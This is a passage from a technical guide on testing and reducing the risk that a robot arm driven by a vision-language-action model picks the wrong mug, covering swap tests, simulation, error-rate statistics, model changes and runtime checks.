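The robots in these trials followed a fixed script, and Kim sorted failures into missed grasps, lost grips, collisions and timeouts, but had no category for taking the wrong object. The 30–70% band would also need to change for a test with two mugs, because an arm that guesses succeeds 50% of the time. That rate falls inside the band, so the search would treat every scene as lying on the boundary. The swap-test pass rate is a better guide, because guessing passes only 25% of the time.

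In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) used language models to write the scenes. One model receives the robot's requirements and a description of its surroundings, and proposes layouts as structured text. A second model criticises them, the first revises them, and a simulator runs the result 50 times. The first model then writes similar layouts if the robot did badly, or different ones if it did well.

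Hodge and colleagues link this search to ISO 21448, because each layout that makes the robot violate a safety limit becomes a known hazardous scenario. Engineers then group the failures by their written descriptions to name the triggering condition, such as "dense clusters of obstacles near the agent's starting point". Over 50 runs in the worst of these layouts, the robot had 89 collisions and ran out of time 15 times.

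The robot was a simulated vehicle that had to visit numbered tiles in order. It succeeded in 82.0% and 79.6% of runs in two sets of random layouts, and less often in the generated layouts. Clutter may explain part of this difference, because the language model usually chose the maximum of ten obstacles and sometimes exceeded it despite its instructions. The generated layouts also covered less of the floor than the random ones, so Hodge and colleagues recommend using both. A kitchen version would need a program to check that each layout stays within the operational domain and that exactly one object fits the request.

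### What simulation can and cannot show

Simulation is well suited to swap tests. A program can exchange the contents of two mugs without moving anything else, record which mug the gripper touches, and repeat the pair of trials thousands of times with no risk of burns. If a policy reaches for the same mug regardless of its contents, the developer has found a weakness to check on the real arm.

The policy reacts to the simulator's images. If simulated water looks like the dry bottom of a mug, the policy may mistake a full mug for an empty one, and that error will look like a misbinding. If simulated water is easier to see than real water, the policy can make fewer errors in simulation than it would with real mugs. Before running swap tests, a developer should show the policy single real and simulated mugs and check that it can tell full from empty equally well in both cases.

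Results may not even carry over from one simulator to another. Kim trained GR00T N1.6 on a group of LIBERO tasks, where it had a 97.65% success rate. The same model failed all 68 scenarios in a different simulator, although a scripted controller completed every one. The objects, tables and camera views also differed, so the simulator's physics and graphics may not be the only cause. All 68 failures were missed grasps, so they provide no evidence about binding. A simulated test of binding is useful only if the arm can pick up a mug that stands alone.

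Zhao and colleagues tested whether simulated training data help a real robot arm choose the correct object. They trained a version of π0.5 on each of four sets of demonstrations and ran each version in 50 real trials, with at least five similar distractors per trial.

| Training demonstrations | Reached the target | Lifted it |
|---|---|---|
| 200 real | 19 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| 200 simulated | 26 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
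| 2,000 simulated | 28 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| 2,000 simulated and 200 real | 34 of 50 | 18 of 50 |

The difference between 19 and 26 could easily be chance, but the difference between 19 and 34 is too large to be chance. Simulated demonstrations can therefore improve a real robot's choices. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't make simulated test scores a reliable substitute for real ones, because they haven't shown that policies that do better in simulation also do better on a real arm.

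A developer can check whether simulation predicts the kitchen arm's real failures by rebuilding some of the simulated scenes on a real counter. The sample should include both scenes the arm passed in simulation and scenes it failed, because a sample of failures alone would not reveal a hazard that the simulator missed. If the real arm fails its swap tests mostly in the same scenes, simulation is a good way to decide where to test next. If it fails in different ones, the developer has to rely on real trials to find the dangerous scenes.

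## How much testing is enough

Swap tests can measure how often the kitchen arm picks the wrong mug in a given set of scenes. To estimate how often someone would get hurt, the developer also needs to know how common those scenes are, what happens after an error, and how reliable the results are from a limited number of trials.

### From error rates to harm per hour

The expected harm per hour is a product of five factors. The values below are invented.

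| Factor | Value | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Picks per hour | 30 | The arm's log |
| Share of picks with the triggering condition | 0.05 | Images of the counter at each pick |
| Chance of misbinding, given the condition | 0.10 | Tests in such scenes |
| Chance that the safety check misses the error | 0.05 | Tests of the check on picks where the model has erred |
| Chance that a missed error injures someone | 0.2 | Burn data and judgment, since nobody can run this trial on people |

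30 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0015 injuries per hour

That is one injury in about 670 hours, or three a year for an arm that works 2,000 hours. If the triggering condition always includes a hot mug, the arm hands over a hot mug in 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 of the dangerous requests, which is 500 times the acceptance criterion of one in 100,000.

Halving any factor halves the risk, so the developer should start with the one that is easiest to change, which here is probably the share of picks with the triggering condition. Keeping hot mugs on a separate shelf might cut that share from one pick in 20 to one in 200, which would lower the risk to one injury in about 6,700 hours without retraining.

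The least certain factor is the chance that the check misses the error. A check that uses the same images as the model may fail in the same scenes, and in the worst case the risk would be 20 times higher. The chance of injury is also uncertain, but an assessor can cautiously set it to 1, which raises the estimated risk only fivefold. Measuring how often the check misses errors is slow because only picks where the model makes an error count. At a misbinding rate of 10%, it takes about 3,000 picks to collect 300 errors, and even if the check catches them all, it could still miss 1% of errors in use.

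### What a clean run proves

If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

At any higher error rate, a clean run of this length would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Upper bound on the error rate | Clean trials needed | Non-stop testing at one minute per trial |
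|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 21 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 208 days |

The last row of the table gives the criterion for the scald, which is "five nines" reliability. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) consider it infeasible to do the testing needed for this level of reliability.

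Testing the model and the check separately would take far fewer trials. If tests show that the model errs at most once in 100 dangerous requests and that the check misses at most one error in 1,000, multiplying the two bounds gives at most one uncaught error in 100,000 dangerous requests. This takes about 3,300 clean trials, though the confidence that both bounds hold is only 90%. However, testing the check requires 2,995 errors. The developer would have to stage them by ordering the arm to pick up the full mug, and staged errors may be easier to catch than real ones.

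### Intervals for an observed error rate

When a test does produce errors, the Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed error rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the 75 wrong choices in 150 Spa-Bench cup trials, the interval is 42.1% to 57.9%.

*Mulligan* (2026), a study of robot learning, uses Wilson's formula because the simpler textbook one breaks down near 0 and 100%. For example, each Spa-Bench policy succeeded in none of 50 counting trials with withheld pairings. The textbook formula gives a zero-width interval for that result, while Wilson's gives 0 to 7.1% at 95% confidence. *Mulligan* sets z to 1, which produces narrower intervals. The interval for 75 in 150 would then be 45.9 to 54.1%, so error bars are comparable only when they use the same confidence level.

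The interval for the cups is also misleading because it pools three policies. Tien-Smith and colleagues ran all three in the same 50 scenes, and the policies failed in 66%, 64% and 24% of them. None of these rates lies within the pooled interval of 42.1 to 57.9%. For π0.5 alone, the 95% interval for failures is 50.1 to 75.9%. The scenes also covered only four withheld pairings, such as "open" with the striped cup, which is little basis for predicting how a policy would handle a fifth pairing.

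Small tests cannot reliably distinguish policies with similar success rates either. *Physical AI* warns that a difference between 60% and 70% over 20 trials may be noise. The 95% Wilson intervals for these results, 38.7 to 78.1% and 48.1 to 85.5%, overlap for most of their length.

### Repeated runs in the same scene

All these formulas assume independent trials. A developer who runs the arm 50 times in each of 20 scenes without an error has 1,000 clean trials, which would put the upper bound on the error rate at 0.3% if the trials were independent. But the model receives nearly the same image in every trial of a scene, so the scene may largely determine the result. If the scene completely determines it, there are only 20 independent results and the upper bound is 13.9%.

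Most cases lie between these extremes. With r runs per scene and a correlation of ρ between runs in the same scene, n trials carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (r − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 trials are worth about 39.

*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) reports an example from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. In six of the ten LIBERO-Object tasks, the target is in the same place in all 50 starting scenes. When the target was moved 8 cm in one task, a model called X-VLA went from succeeding in every scene to failing in every scene. Across the tasks, X-VLA succeeded in 97.8% of the standard scenes and 22.1% of a selection of scenes with shifted targets, while another model, π0.5, succeeded in 98.2% and 89.5%. More runs in the standard scenes would have narrowed the intervals around the success rates without revealing this difference.

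Resampling by scene, also called a cluster bootstrap, corrects the interval:

1. Group the results by scene.
2. Draw as many scenes as there were in the test, at random and with replacement, and keep all the runs from each scene drawn.
3. Calculate the error rate.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the error rates.

If runs in a scene tend to succeed or fail together, the error rate varies more from draw to draw and the interval widens. *RoboRecover* (2026), a benchmark of how robots recover from mistakes, uses 10,000 draws over 183 clusters of related trials. *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) resamples the starting states within ten fixed tasks, so its intervals account for new starting states but not for new tasks.

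Resampling fails when there are no errors, because every draw gives a rate of zero. A cautious developer can instead use 3/n, where n is the number of scenes. Resampling also tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are few scenes. For the kitchen arm, the two trials of a swap test should be resampled as one unit, and new scenes usually provide more information than repeats. *Physical AI* adds that trials can be correlated through a shared setup or operator or through continuous operation, so it helps to spread them over several days and operators.

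### Testing where errors are likely

In 800 randomly chosen picks, only about 40 would include the triggering condition. The developer can run 400 trials with the condition and 400 without it, then weight each error rate by how often such picks occur in use. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, give the formula for road vehicles:

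θ = Σ wᵢ · θᵢ

The overall error rate θ is the sum of each group's error rate θᵢ multiplied by its share of use wᵢ. For the arm, the results might look like this:

| Scenes | Share of picks | Errors in 400 trials | Contribution to the overall error rate | 95% upper bound on the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the triggering condition | 5% | 40 | 0.50% | 0.64% |
| Without it | 95% | 0 | 0% | 0.71% |

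The ordinary scenes produced no errors in testing, but they are so common that they could account for as many errors in use as the known trigger. Reducing the upper bound on their error rate to 0.05% would take about 5,700 error-free trials. The risk product at the start of this section omits these errors, some of which could involve a hot mug.

Zhao and colleagues show that dividing trials equally among groups of scenes is better than random sampling at finding errors only if the group with the errors makes up a smaller share of real use than of the tests. For example, a group that accounts for 5% of picks gets 20% of the trials if there are five groups, but only 5% if there are 20, which is no better than random sampling.

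An automated search for failures favours difficult scenes, so its results need another correction. Importance sampling weights each result by the probability of the scene occurring in use, divided by the probability of the search choosing it. A developer who does not know the second probability can use the search to find errors but not to estimate how often they would occur in use. The probability of a scene occurring in use is also an estimate and can change, for instance when people drink more tea in winter.

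### Stopping early

Developers often add trials when a result is disappointing. Suppose a developer plans to run 2,995 trials without an error, but the arm makes one. A test planned from the start to allow one error needs 4,742 trials, so the developer runs another 1,747, all without error. The arm has now had two chances to pass. If its true error rate were exactly one in 1,000, it would pass 7.6% of the time, instead of the 5% for either test alone.

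Sequential tests let evaluators check the results repeatedly as trials accumulate. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a sequential test for comparing two policies. The evaluator sets a maximum number of trials and an acceptable chance of a false result. After each pair of trials, the evaluator uses STEP to decide whether to declare one policy better or run another pair. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best existing sequential methods.

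A later method, N-SCORE, also accepts partial credit, such as half a point for reaching the right mug. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe it as collecting evidence in a running total X, which starts at 1:

Xₙ = Xₙ₋₁ · (1 + ξ · (r_new − r_old))

The scores r lie between 0 and 1. X works like a gambler's money, and ξ is the stake, a number between 0 and 1 that the method sets from earlier trials. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the chance that X ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the evaluator checks it. With a constant stake of 0.5, each trial in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies X by 1.5, so eight such wins without a loss take X past 20.

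N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests. However, if the score rewards a firm grip, a policy can win by gripping better, even if it mixes up the mugs just as often. The savings also shrink when errors are rare, because two policies that each err once in 100,000 requests will tie in nearly every trial, and ties leave X unchanged. Both methods compare policies, whereas the acceptance criterion sets an absolute limit for a single policy.

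### Adding simulated runs

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. The developer runs n scenes both on the real arm and in simulation, and another N scenes only in simulation. In the simplest version, the estimate is

(average simulated result in the N scenes) + (average of real minus simulated result in the n scenes)

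If the arm errs in 4% of 10,000 simulated scenes, that rate can be corrected using 200 scenes run both in simulation and on the real robot. If it errs in 4.5% of those simulated runs and 7% of the real ones, the gap is 2.5 percentage points. Adding the gap to the original 4% gives an estimated real error rate of 6.5%.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a real arm with about 120 objects, using 60 paired trials at a time. When real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72, the method needed more than 25% fewer real trials, and at 0.59 it needed more than 20% fewer. In a third experiment the correlation was about −0.05, and simulation didn't help. The intervals remain valid even with a poor simulator, but it doesn't make them narrower.

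The method offers little help with very rare errors. Even if the real and simulated results agree in all 200 paired scenes, the real arm could still err in up to 1.5% of scenes where the simulated one succeeds, and running more simulations cannot reduce that figure.

Zhao and colleagues instead propose certifying the simulator first. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios, and the simulator must match the real rate to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. It passes only after the developer improves it. The developer then runs 50,000 simulated scenarios, adds the two-point tolerance and gets a 90% interval of 0.7 to 5.0%. But the 500 real scenarios alone give a Wilson interval of 2.3 to 5.0% at the same confidence level, so the simulations did not lower the upper limit. A tighter tolerance would make the simulations useful, but certifying the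 simulator to that tolerance would take more real scenarios. Zhao and colleagues caution that a simulator can match the real failure rate while producing very different failures.

### Conditions nobody has seen

The Good–Turing rule estimates the chance that the next pick brings a new type of condition as f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once in n picks. If ten types have each appeared once in 5,000 picks, the chance is about 10/5,000 = 0.2%. At 30 picks an hour, the arm would meet a new type about every 17 hours at first. Because the estimate rests on only ten observations, the true chance could plausibly be from 0.1% to 0.4%.

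The rule works because the number of types seen only once indicates how many equally rare types have not yet appeared. *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing. The first error a test finds would be a new type, though most new types in a kitchen will be harmless. So if a test has found no errors so far, the estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals one.

The result depends on how finely the developer divides the types. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the rule to conditions with too few examples. Its data from body-worn motion sensors had 14 states when divided by activity alone, and 78 when also divided by sensor tilt and movement intensity. With a still finer division, about 95% of use fell into states with fewer than five examples. If the types are fine enough, every pick is the only one of its type and the estimate reaches 100%.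 The developer should therefore decide which properties define a type before looking at the data.

The picks must also come from the kitchens where the arm will work, since 5,000 picks in one office are weak evidence about another. Recalculating the estimate as data accumulate shows whether the chance of a new type is falling. If ten types have appeared exactly once after 5,000 picks and 20 have after 10,000, the estimated chance has not fallen, which suggests a long tail of rare conditions. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that when the tail is long, finding enough of the unknown hazards before release may be economically infeasible.

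### What a noise certificate covers

A developer might offer a certificate of robustness to pixel noise as evidence of safety. Such a certificate promises that the policy's action stays the same, or nearly so, when every pixel changes by no more than a small amount ε:

π(o + δ, l) ≈ π(o, l) whenever |δ| ≤ ε

The certificate compares the policy's action on a noisy image with its action on the clean image, not with the correct action. If the arm wrongly reaches for the hot mug when the image is clean, the certificate guarantees that it will also do so when the image is slightly noisy.

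A swap test requires nearly the opposite. Pouring the water into the other mug changes the pixels inside both mugs, and the arm should then choose the other mug. If ε were large enough to cover that change, the policy would have to act the same way in both scenes and so fail the test.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, measured noise tolerance in a VLA that drives cars. They used tests rather than a mathematical proof, but their method had the same limitation. They counted a noise level as safe if the average path error stayed within 15% of the error with clean images, so mistakes the model already made with clean images did not count against it. The model tolerated more noise in scenes with stop signals than in lane keeping. Yet among failures where noise changed the model's stated reasoning, 11.8% of those at stop signals were in the two most severe groups, compared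 with 2.9% of those in lane keeping. They measured severity as distance from the path driven with clean images, which is only a rough proxy for danger.

VLAs are also too large to verify by proof. Corsi and colleagues instead add a small network that makes the final choice of movement, and verify only that network. It has two layers of 32 units and receives simple signals, such as distances from a laser scanner, along with a summary from the large model. The verification covers every possible summary, including wrong ones. A network like this could keep the arm from hitting someone, but distance readings don't show which mug is hot.

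### After a model update

A new version of the model may misbind in different scenes, so the old error rate no longer applies. Zhao and colleagues note that software updates break the usual assumption of a constant failure rate. The test scenes, the burn data and the records of how often hot mugs stand within reach remain useful. The check's miss rate must be measured again, because the new model may make errors that the check is worse at catching.

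An unchanged success rate is weak evidence that nothing else has changed. Lin and colleagues compared four VLAs on the same simulated tasks and found small differences in the gripper's path even when both models in a pair succeeded. These were separate models, and two versions of one model may differ less. But if the path shifts by a centimetre or two, the gripper could knock over a hot mug next to the target.

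The developer can run the old and new versions in the same scenes and look for errors that only the new one makes. In *Mulligan*, the operator sets up each scene and runs every policy in it under an anonymous label, so that the operator cannot favour one. Totals alone can hide new errors. If the old version errs in 40 of 400 scenes and the new one in only 30, 12 of those 30 may still be scenes that the old version handled correctly.

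Even if the new version makes no new errors in 3,000 independent scenes, the update could have introduced errors in up to one scene in 1,000. A developer who ran 300,000 trials to show that the old version met the scald criterion would need about 300,000 more to show the same for the new version by testing alone.

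## Reducing the risk by design and by checks during operation

The usual order of safety measures also applies to misbinding: removing the hazard, changing the design, adding a check and, as a last resort, warning people. The earlier measures depend less on other things going right. For example, keeping a kettle in another room protects people at the counter from being scalded by it whatever the arm does, while a warning works only if someone notices it and reacts in time.

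For the kitchen arm, the measures at the top also remain effective after a model update. A developer who retrains the model has to measure its misbinding rate again, but retraining doesn't change which shelves the arm can reach.

### Measures outside the model

Several simple changes to the kitchen would make the arm less likely to confuse the hot mug with the empty one, or would reduce the danger when it does.

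| Measure | What it changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hot drinks stand on a shelf beyond the arm's reach | The arm cannot pick them up | Someone leaves a hot mug on the counter |
| Hot drinks go in tall blue cups, never in white mugs | The arm can tell the two apart by shape and colour | Someone pours tea into a white mug |
| Every hot drink has a lid | Less water spills, and the lid marks the full mugs | A full mug without a lid looks more like an empty one |
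| The arm sets mugs down on a tray instead of handing them over | The person has time to look before touching the mug | A person in a hurry grabs it without looking |
| The arm rejects requests that identify a mug by its contents | The choice no longer depends on "empty" or "full" | The model attaches a position or colour to the wrong mug instead |

A lid hides the water, so the model has to rely on the lid itself as the sign that a mug is full. This works as long as people use lids consistently, but a policy that has learned this sign will make more errors when someone leaves a full mug uncovered. The developer should therefore include full mugs without lids in the swap tests.

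Excluding hot drinks from the operational domain also requires a way to enforce the exclusion. A limit on how far the arm can move works well, because engineers can specify it exactly and test it like any other safety function.

The arm could also clear extra objects from the counter before it starts a task. *StageCraft* (Pangaonkar, Rath and colleagues, 2026) gives a vision-language model recordings of a policy's earlier attempts, labelled as successes or failures. The model identifies which sets of extra objects the policy performed best with. Before a new task, it picks the largest of these sets that is already on the table, and the robot removes every other extra object, including any that never appeared in the recordings. On a real arm, this raised the success rates of two VLAs by an average of 40 percentage points across three kinds of task.

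StageCraft is better suited to clutter than to the two mugs. To clear away the hot mug, the system must first identify which mug is hot, which is the same decision the policy gets wrong. It would then have to carry near-boiling water across the counter. A person who puts the hot mug on the right shelf avoids both problems.

### Weakening the habit

If hot mugs can still end up within the arm's reach, the next option is to change the model. Some changes reduce habit, which makes a policy override its instruction, and others reduce wrong binding. Before choosing a change, a developer needs to know whether habit or wrong binding causes most of the arm's errors.

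Balancing the demonstrations is the most direct way to counter habit. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 with 20 real demonstrations of the main task in each scene and zero, one or two of each alternative, such as taking the left cup instead of the middle one. Across four alternative tasks with ten trials each, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of the alternatives, 8 with one of each and 22 with two of each. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a few well-chosen demonstrations can substantially improve success on alternative tasks.

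The same team developed counterfactual action guidance, which corrects for habit while the robot is running. At each step, the system computes one movement with the instruction and another without it. The difference between them is an estimate of what the instruction contributes, and the method exaggerates it:

a = a_without + ω · (a_with − a_without)

Setting ω = 1 gives the ordinary policy. Fang and colleagues used ω = 1.5 for π0.5 and ω = 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relies more heavily on the image.

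Suppose that without an instruction, the kitchen arm would move 10 mm to the right, towards the hot mug. With the request for the empty mug, it would move only 2 mm to the right, so the instruction contributes 8 mm to the left. Setting ω = 1.5 increases that contribution to 12 mm, and the arm moves 2 mm to the left, towards the empty mug. If the instruction contributed only 2 mm before scaling, the arm would still move 7 mm to the right with the same ω.

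On LIBERO-CF, the benchmark of familiar scenes with new instructions, guidance using a second model trained without instructions raised π0.5's contact with the right object from 30.8% to 46.3%. Guidance that reused π0.5 itself, with the instruction left out, reached 40.5%. With the second model, the arm still touched the habitual object in 52.2% of trials, down from 65.6%.

In tests on a real arm with three identical cups or cans, guidance increased contact with the right one by about 17 percentage points. Guidance also helped when combined with extra demonstrations, raising success from 22 to 30 out of 40 with two demonstrations of each alternative.

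Stronger guidance can exaggerate the arm's movements and make them less precise. Guidance can also worsen the effect of a wrong binding. If the model has attached "empty" to the hot mug, the instruction directs the arm towards that mug, and guidance strengthens that movement.

Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, address an earlier cause of the trouble. Ordinary robot training rewards only correct movements, so it can overwrite what the original vision-language model had learned about objects and words. In their tests, the model lost 94% of its accuracy on questions about images within 10,000 training steps. Their method, Anchor-Align, adds two terms to the quantity that training minimises:

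L = L_action + λ₁ · L_anchor + λ₂ · L_align

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong movements. The anchor term penalises the squared difference, layer by layer, between the model's internal vectors and those of a frozen copy of the original model. The alignment term makes the model predict a word for the direction of each demonstrated movement, such as "left" or "up", from the same image. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the anchor and alignment terms count. With both terms, the model kept about 65% of its original accuracy on image questions.

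In one test, researchers trained a policy to pick up a green mug, then asked it for a pink one in the same scene. After ordinary training, the arm took the green mug in 90% of 20 trials. After Anchor-Align training, it took the pink mug every time, but placed it on the plate in only 40% of trials.

Dalal and colleagues also sorted the failures from all their trials on that arm:

| Failure | Ordinary training | Anchor-Align |
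|---|---|---|
| Approached the wrong object | 10 | 1 |
| Chose a distractor with similar features, such as green grapes for green broccoli | 7 | 0 |
| Repeated a memorised path | 15 | 9 |
| Reached the target but did not grasp it | 15 | 8 |
| Grasped the target but released it wrongly | 12 | 13 |

Wrong choices fell sharply, but the robot still acted out of habit in nine trials. In simulated tasks with the objects rearranged, success rose from 2.3% to only 22.6%. Anchoring also cannot preserve an ability that the original model never had, so a robot model anchored to an original model that often misbinds could have the same weakness.

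### Strengthening the binding

People avoid binding errors by attending to one object at a time, and Haputhanthri and colleagues trained vision-language models to do something similar. The model lists the coordinates, shape and colour of each object in turn before answering the question. It might list a white mug at one position on the counter as empty and another beside it as full before choosing between them.

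Writing coordinates would help little if the model's attention stayed spread over the whole scene. In Molmo, an open model whose developers trained it to point, attention settled on each object as the model wrote that object's coordinates. Replacing the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another tended to make the model write the other object's coordinates, so the attention was guiding the answer.

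Pointing also helped a model count in scenes with more objects than it had seen in training. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL to point before answering and another to answer directly, using scenes with up to ten objects. Both versions learned to count in these scenes. In scenes with 11 to 15 objects, the direct version's accuracy fell to 0%, while the pointing version still counted well.

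That study did not involve controlling a robot, and the training used computer-generated scenes, each with a correct list of its objects. Haputhanthri and colleagues doubt that this kind of training is feasible for a broad range of tasks. A kitchen with six kinds of object is a narrower problem, so a developer could plausibly label enough counter scenes by hand. Even then, the model's list would be out of date if someone moved a mug after the model wrote it.

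Another approach is to train the model on near misses, called hard negatives. Chodavarapu gave models questions with one right answer and two wrong ones. For a question about colour, one wrong answer was the colour of another object in the image. Choosing that answer is a misbinding, so this training targets the error directly.

The training did not fix the error. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on these attribute questions went from 73.3% to 72.4%, though the test had only about 100 of them and could have missed a small gain. Across all question types, the model's accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points with the image and by 5.4 points when a grey square replaced the image. Much of what the model learned therefore came from patterns in the questions.

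Accuracy on spatial relations improved more, rising on a separate benchmark from 57.6% to 60.8% for LLaVA-1.5, from 63.8% to 69.8% for Idefics2 and from 62.8% to 85.9% for LLaVA-NeXT. Training of this kind might therefore help more with "the mug next to the kettle" than with "the empty mug". It also made LLaVA-1.5 answer "yes" more often. On the hardest set of questions about whether an object was present, its share of "yes" answers rose from 43% to 62%, although "yes" was correct only half the time. This matters for safety because a kitchen arm with that bias would be more likely to identify one of two full mugs as empty.

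### Moving the choice to another model

A developer can also leave the VLA to control the movement and let a separate vision-language model choose the object. The system in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, called OBEYED-VLA, works like this:

1. A segmentation network outlines every object in the images from the main camera and the wrist camera.
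2. The system prints a number on each outlined object in the main image, and a vision-language model picks the numbers that fit the instruction.
3. The vision-language model finds the same objects in the wrist camera's image, using cut-outs from the main image for comparison.
4. The system blanks out everything else and converts what remains into a depth image, which shows shape and distance but not colour or texture. Only this image goes to the VLA.

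With seven distractors on the table, the arm succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for VLAs that received the full images. When the requested object was missing, it correctly did nothing in about 95% of trials, while the best of the other VLAs managed about 40%. It also chose correctly by position, as in "the left object", about 75% of the time. When the system chose separately in each camera view instead of matching the two views, success on this last task fell from 73% to 43%.

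The distractors in these trials were different groceries, so the results are weak evidence about identical mugs. If the vision-language model picks the hot mug, the VLA receives an image with no other mug in it and cannot correct the error. Even if the model picks the right mug, blanking out the hot one hides an obstacle from the VLA, and the arm might knock it over. The segmentation network can also merge objects that stand close together, in which case the VLA would receive both mugs as a single object.

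A lighter method is to rewrite the instruction. Robot datasets contain few ways of describing an object, so a policy may fail on "bread" but succeed on "the brown round object". *VLA Grounder* (Shodiev, Kachaev and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model to rewrite instructions in this way. During training, the model proposes several versions of an instruction, the unchanged VLA tries each one, and the model becomes more likely to produce the versions that lead to success.

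On a real arm, the rewritten instructions raised the number of trials in which the gripper reached the right object from 26 to 38 out of 50. Shodiev and colleagues had trained the rewriter only in simulation and with a different VLA, so it had learned more than how to phrase instructions for one policy.

For the kitchen arm, a useful rewrite would turn "the empty mug" into "the white mug on the left". The rewriter would then have to bind "empty" to the right mug instead of the VLA doing so. If it chose the wrong mug, the arm would receive a clear request for the hot one. In an automatic audit of 6,416 rewritten instructions, 1.11% changed the intended object or destination. The audit used a model from the same family as the rewriter, so it may have missed errors that the two share. If the same rate applied to requests for an empty mug beside a hot one, the rewriter's errors alone would exceed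 the scald limit by a factor of about 1,000, unless a later check caught them.

### Checks before the handover

None of these changes brings the misbinding rate close to one in 100,000, so the arm also needs a runtime monitor, a program that watches the robot as it works and can stop or correct it. To detect misbinding, the monitor must first determine which mug the arm is reaching for. The VLA outputs only movements, so the monitor must infer the target from the gripper's path or wait until the fingers are about to close.

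A separate perception system can examine the chosen mug and report whether it contains liquid. It should receive an image cropped to that mug, so that it cannot attribute a neighbouring object's properties to it. However, tests by Xu and colleagues showed that cropping does not help every model. A camera directly above the counter would also help, since it can show the bottom of a deep mug.

The arm can refuse to move, or ask for clarification, when two objects fit the request or none does. This rule catches the error when the model treats both mugs as empty, but not when it swaps the two mugs' contents, because exactly one mug then appears to fit.

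The robot can ask the user to confirm its choice, since the person at the counter can usually see which mug is empty. But "Shall I bring the empty mug?" invites a yes whichever mug the arm has chosen. It would be better for the robot to hold its gripper above the mug and ask "This one?", so that the person has to look.

A robot arm can check that a mug is empty by lifting it a centimetre and weighing it before going any further. If an empty mug weighs 350 g, one with 250 ml of water weighs about 600 g, and a limit of 380 g would detect anything over 30 ml. This check is easier with identical mugs, which are hard for the model to tell apart, because they all weigh the same when empty. With a mixed set, the limit would have to be looser, or the system would have to recognise each mug first. A spoon left in an empty mug could cause a false alarm.

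**Measuring the temperature.** An infrared sensor pointed into the mug can measure the temperature of the water's surface, unless a lid blocks its view. A sensor pointed at the outside could fail to detect that a freshly filled mug is hot, because heat can take tens of seconds to pass through a thick wall. Unlike weighing, a temperature check measures the property that causes the burn, so it would let a mug of cold water pass, which would annoy the person but not burn them.

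If a check finds a problem after the arm has lifted the mug, a simple fixed program should put the mug back, since the VLA may never have been trained to do that.

Checking weight and temperature doesn't catch every misbinding. A mug of cow's milk weighs the same as a mug of oat milk, so to serve a person with an allergy, the arm would need to ask the user or read an electronic tag in the base of each mug.

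### When the check makes the same mistake

*FIT-MAC* describes one of the few monitors built to detect when a robot arm is reaching for the wrong object. A language model extracts from the instruction the target and its relation to other objects. An object detector finds the candidates, and a vision-language model settles doubtful cases. The system locks onto the chosen object and tracks the arm's progress towards it. If confidence in the lock falls, or the lock no longer fits the scene, the system chooses again. If the arm stalls or takes too long, a simple controller takes over and moves the gripper to the locked object.

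A method that corrects both the robot's choice of object and its movement raised OpenVLA's average success from 45.9% to 78.7% in LIBERO tasks with changed positions, instructions, objects or surroundings. Most of the gain came from better grasping and placing. Success was 73.5% without the object correction and 54.7% without the movement correction.

The monitor can also lock onto the wrong object, as it did when it picked the bowl next to the ramekin instead of the one next to the cookie box. The progress check could not reveal the error because it measures the distance to the locked object, so an arm moving smoothly towards the wrong bowl counts as making good progress. The system can test the lock against the instruction again, but a model that confused the two bowls once may well do so again.

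When several objects fit the description, the system's scoring rule picks the one nearest the gripper. If there were two mugs and the system couldn't tell which was empty, it might pick the closer one when it should ask.

The cost of such shared mistakes is easy to calculate. Let m₀ be the share of errors the check misses when its mistakes are independent of the policy's, and s the share of the policy's errors that the check is certain to repeat. The check then misses

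m = s + (1 − s) · m₀

With m₀ = 5% and s = 30%, the miss rate is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.335, so the check misses about one error in three instead of the one in 20 it seemed to miss.

| Share of the policy's errors that the check repeats | Errors missed if m₀ is 5% | Errors missed if m₀ is 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0% |
| 5% | 9.75% | 5% |
| 30% | 33.5% | 30% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

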